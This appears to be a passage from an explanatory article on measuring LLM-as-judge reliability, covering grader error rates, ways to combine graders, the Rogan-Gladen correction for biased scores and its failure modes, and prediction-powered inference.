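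Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest grader. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest figure. Its d′ is about 1.1, the same as that of the hypothetical grader with rates of 96% and 25%. By this estimate, Gemini had a stricter threshold than that grader but was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

Combining graders had limited benefit because they often made the same mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid items went undetected by all 14 graders. Jain and colleagues compared several ways of estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid. The table shows each method's largest error, in percentage points, across the models whose feedback people had checked.

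| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single grader | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing votes | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after repairing missing votes | 2.8 |
| Regression, no human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression, labels for five other models | 1.2 |

The majority vote counted feedback as valid if at least eight of the 14 graders accepted it. About 10% of the votes were missing at first, mostly because a grader's output didn't match the required format, and these missing votes alone could leave valid feedback short of eight. The minority veto counted feedback as invalid if at least four graders objected. Missing votes affected the veto much less because they didn't count as objections.

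The veto raised the share of invalid feedback rejected from 19% to 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its error of 2.8 points is a somewhat optimistic estimate, because the researchers needed human labels to choose four as the best number of objections. On models not used to make that choice, the largest error was 4.4 points.

The regression estimates each grader's true positive and true negative rates and each model's share of valid feedback. It can't work well without human labels, because lenient graders judging mediocre feedback can produce the same votes as accurate graders judging good feedback. With labels for one model, it matched the best vote, and with labels for five, its largest error fell to 1.2 points. All six models checked produced between 86% and 96% valid feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a much weaker model.

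### Correcting a biased grader's score

With a single grader whose error rates are known, the correction needs only one equation. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the grader's true positive rate and q₀ its true negative rate. The grader marks an answer as correct in two situations. The answer may be correct and the grader accepts it, which happens for a share θq₁ of all answers. Or the answer may be wrong and the grader accepts it anyway, which happens for a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The total share graded correct is therefore

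p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = (1 − q₀) + θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee and colleagues recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a system is right half the time, the grader accepts 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of all answers correctly and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% incorrectly, so the system's measured accuracy is 60%. The formula gives the true accuracy, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

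An agreeable grader doesn't always report too high a score. The two kinds of error cancel when the number of wrong answers it accepts equals the number of correct answers it rejects, that is, when (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = θ(1 − q₁). This gives

θ = (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁),

which is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% in the example. The grader's scores are too high below a true accuracy of 75% and too low above it. It would give a system that is right 90% of the time only 84%.

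This also helps explain how the minority veto could give good estimates even though it missed more than two thirds of the invalid feedback. Its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel when about 94% of the feedback is valid, which is close to the true figure for most of the models tested. If only half of a model's feedback were valid, a grader with the same error rates would report 82% as valid.

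### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so it fails as q₀ + q₁ approaches one. When the sum is exactly one, as with a grader that accepts everything or flips a coin, p equals 1 − q₀ regardless of the true accuracy, so no formula can recover the true accuracy from p.

When the two rates add up to just above one, the formula is valid in principle but magnifies errors in its inputs. For a grader with rates of 96% and 25%, the divisor is 0.21, so an error of one point in p becomes nearly five points in θ. Errors in the estimated rates matter too. Suppose people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate these rates, and the system being graded is right 92.5% of the time. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 17 points, even if the grader scores an unlimited number of answers. If people instead labelled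 200 of the system's answers at random and ignored the grader, the margin would be about four points.

A corrected grader beats human labels alone only if it is accurate enough. If both rates are equal, Lee and colleagues' condition requires each to be at least about 85% for a system that is right half the time. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

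The rates q₁ and q₀ must also be the same on the labelled answers used to measure them as on the test answers being graded. The share of correct answers can differ between the two sets without biasing the estimate by itself, because one rate is measured only on correct answers and the other only on incorrect ones. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the formula's estimates stayed unbiased when true accuracy was 50% in the test set and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the labelled set.

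The correction can fail if the wrong answers become harder to recognise. On the random version of POPE, InstructBLIP said yes to 95.1% of the objects that were present and no to 82.0% of those that were absent. If a researcher used these rates to correct its yes-ratio of 73.0% on the adversarial version, the formula would estimate that 71% of the objects were present, when the true figure is 50%. The same could happen to a grader calibrated on crude mistakes and then used on subtle ones, or on answers with plausible explanations, since Cai and colleagues found that such explanations make models more likely to accept an answer.

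Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the grader's average error on a labelled sample and subtracts it from the grader's score. This works well if the labelled sample comes from the same answers as the rest of the test, but not if the share of correct answers changes. The grader in the example scores a system 10 points too high if that system is right half the time. If a system is right 90% of the time, the grader gives it 84%, and subtracting 10 points lowers that to 74%.

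Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, extends prediction-powered inference to nine common statistical tests and warns against running such tests on a model's uncorrected grades. In his simulations, uncorrected grades produced too many false findings of a difference. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when the grader agreed almost perfectly with people. A plausible reason is that when a grader has little random error, even a small bias toward one system can look statistically significant. High agreement with human graders is therefore not enough to justify using a model's grades without correction.
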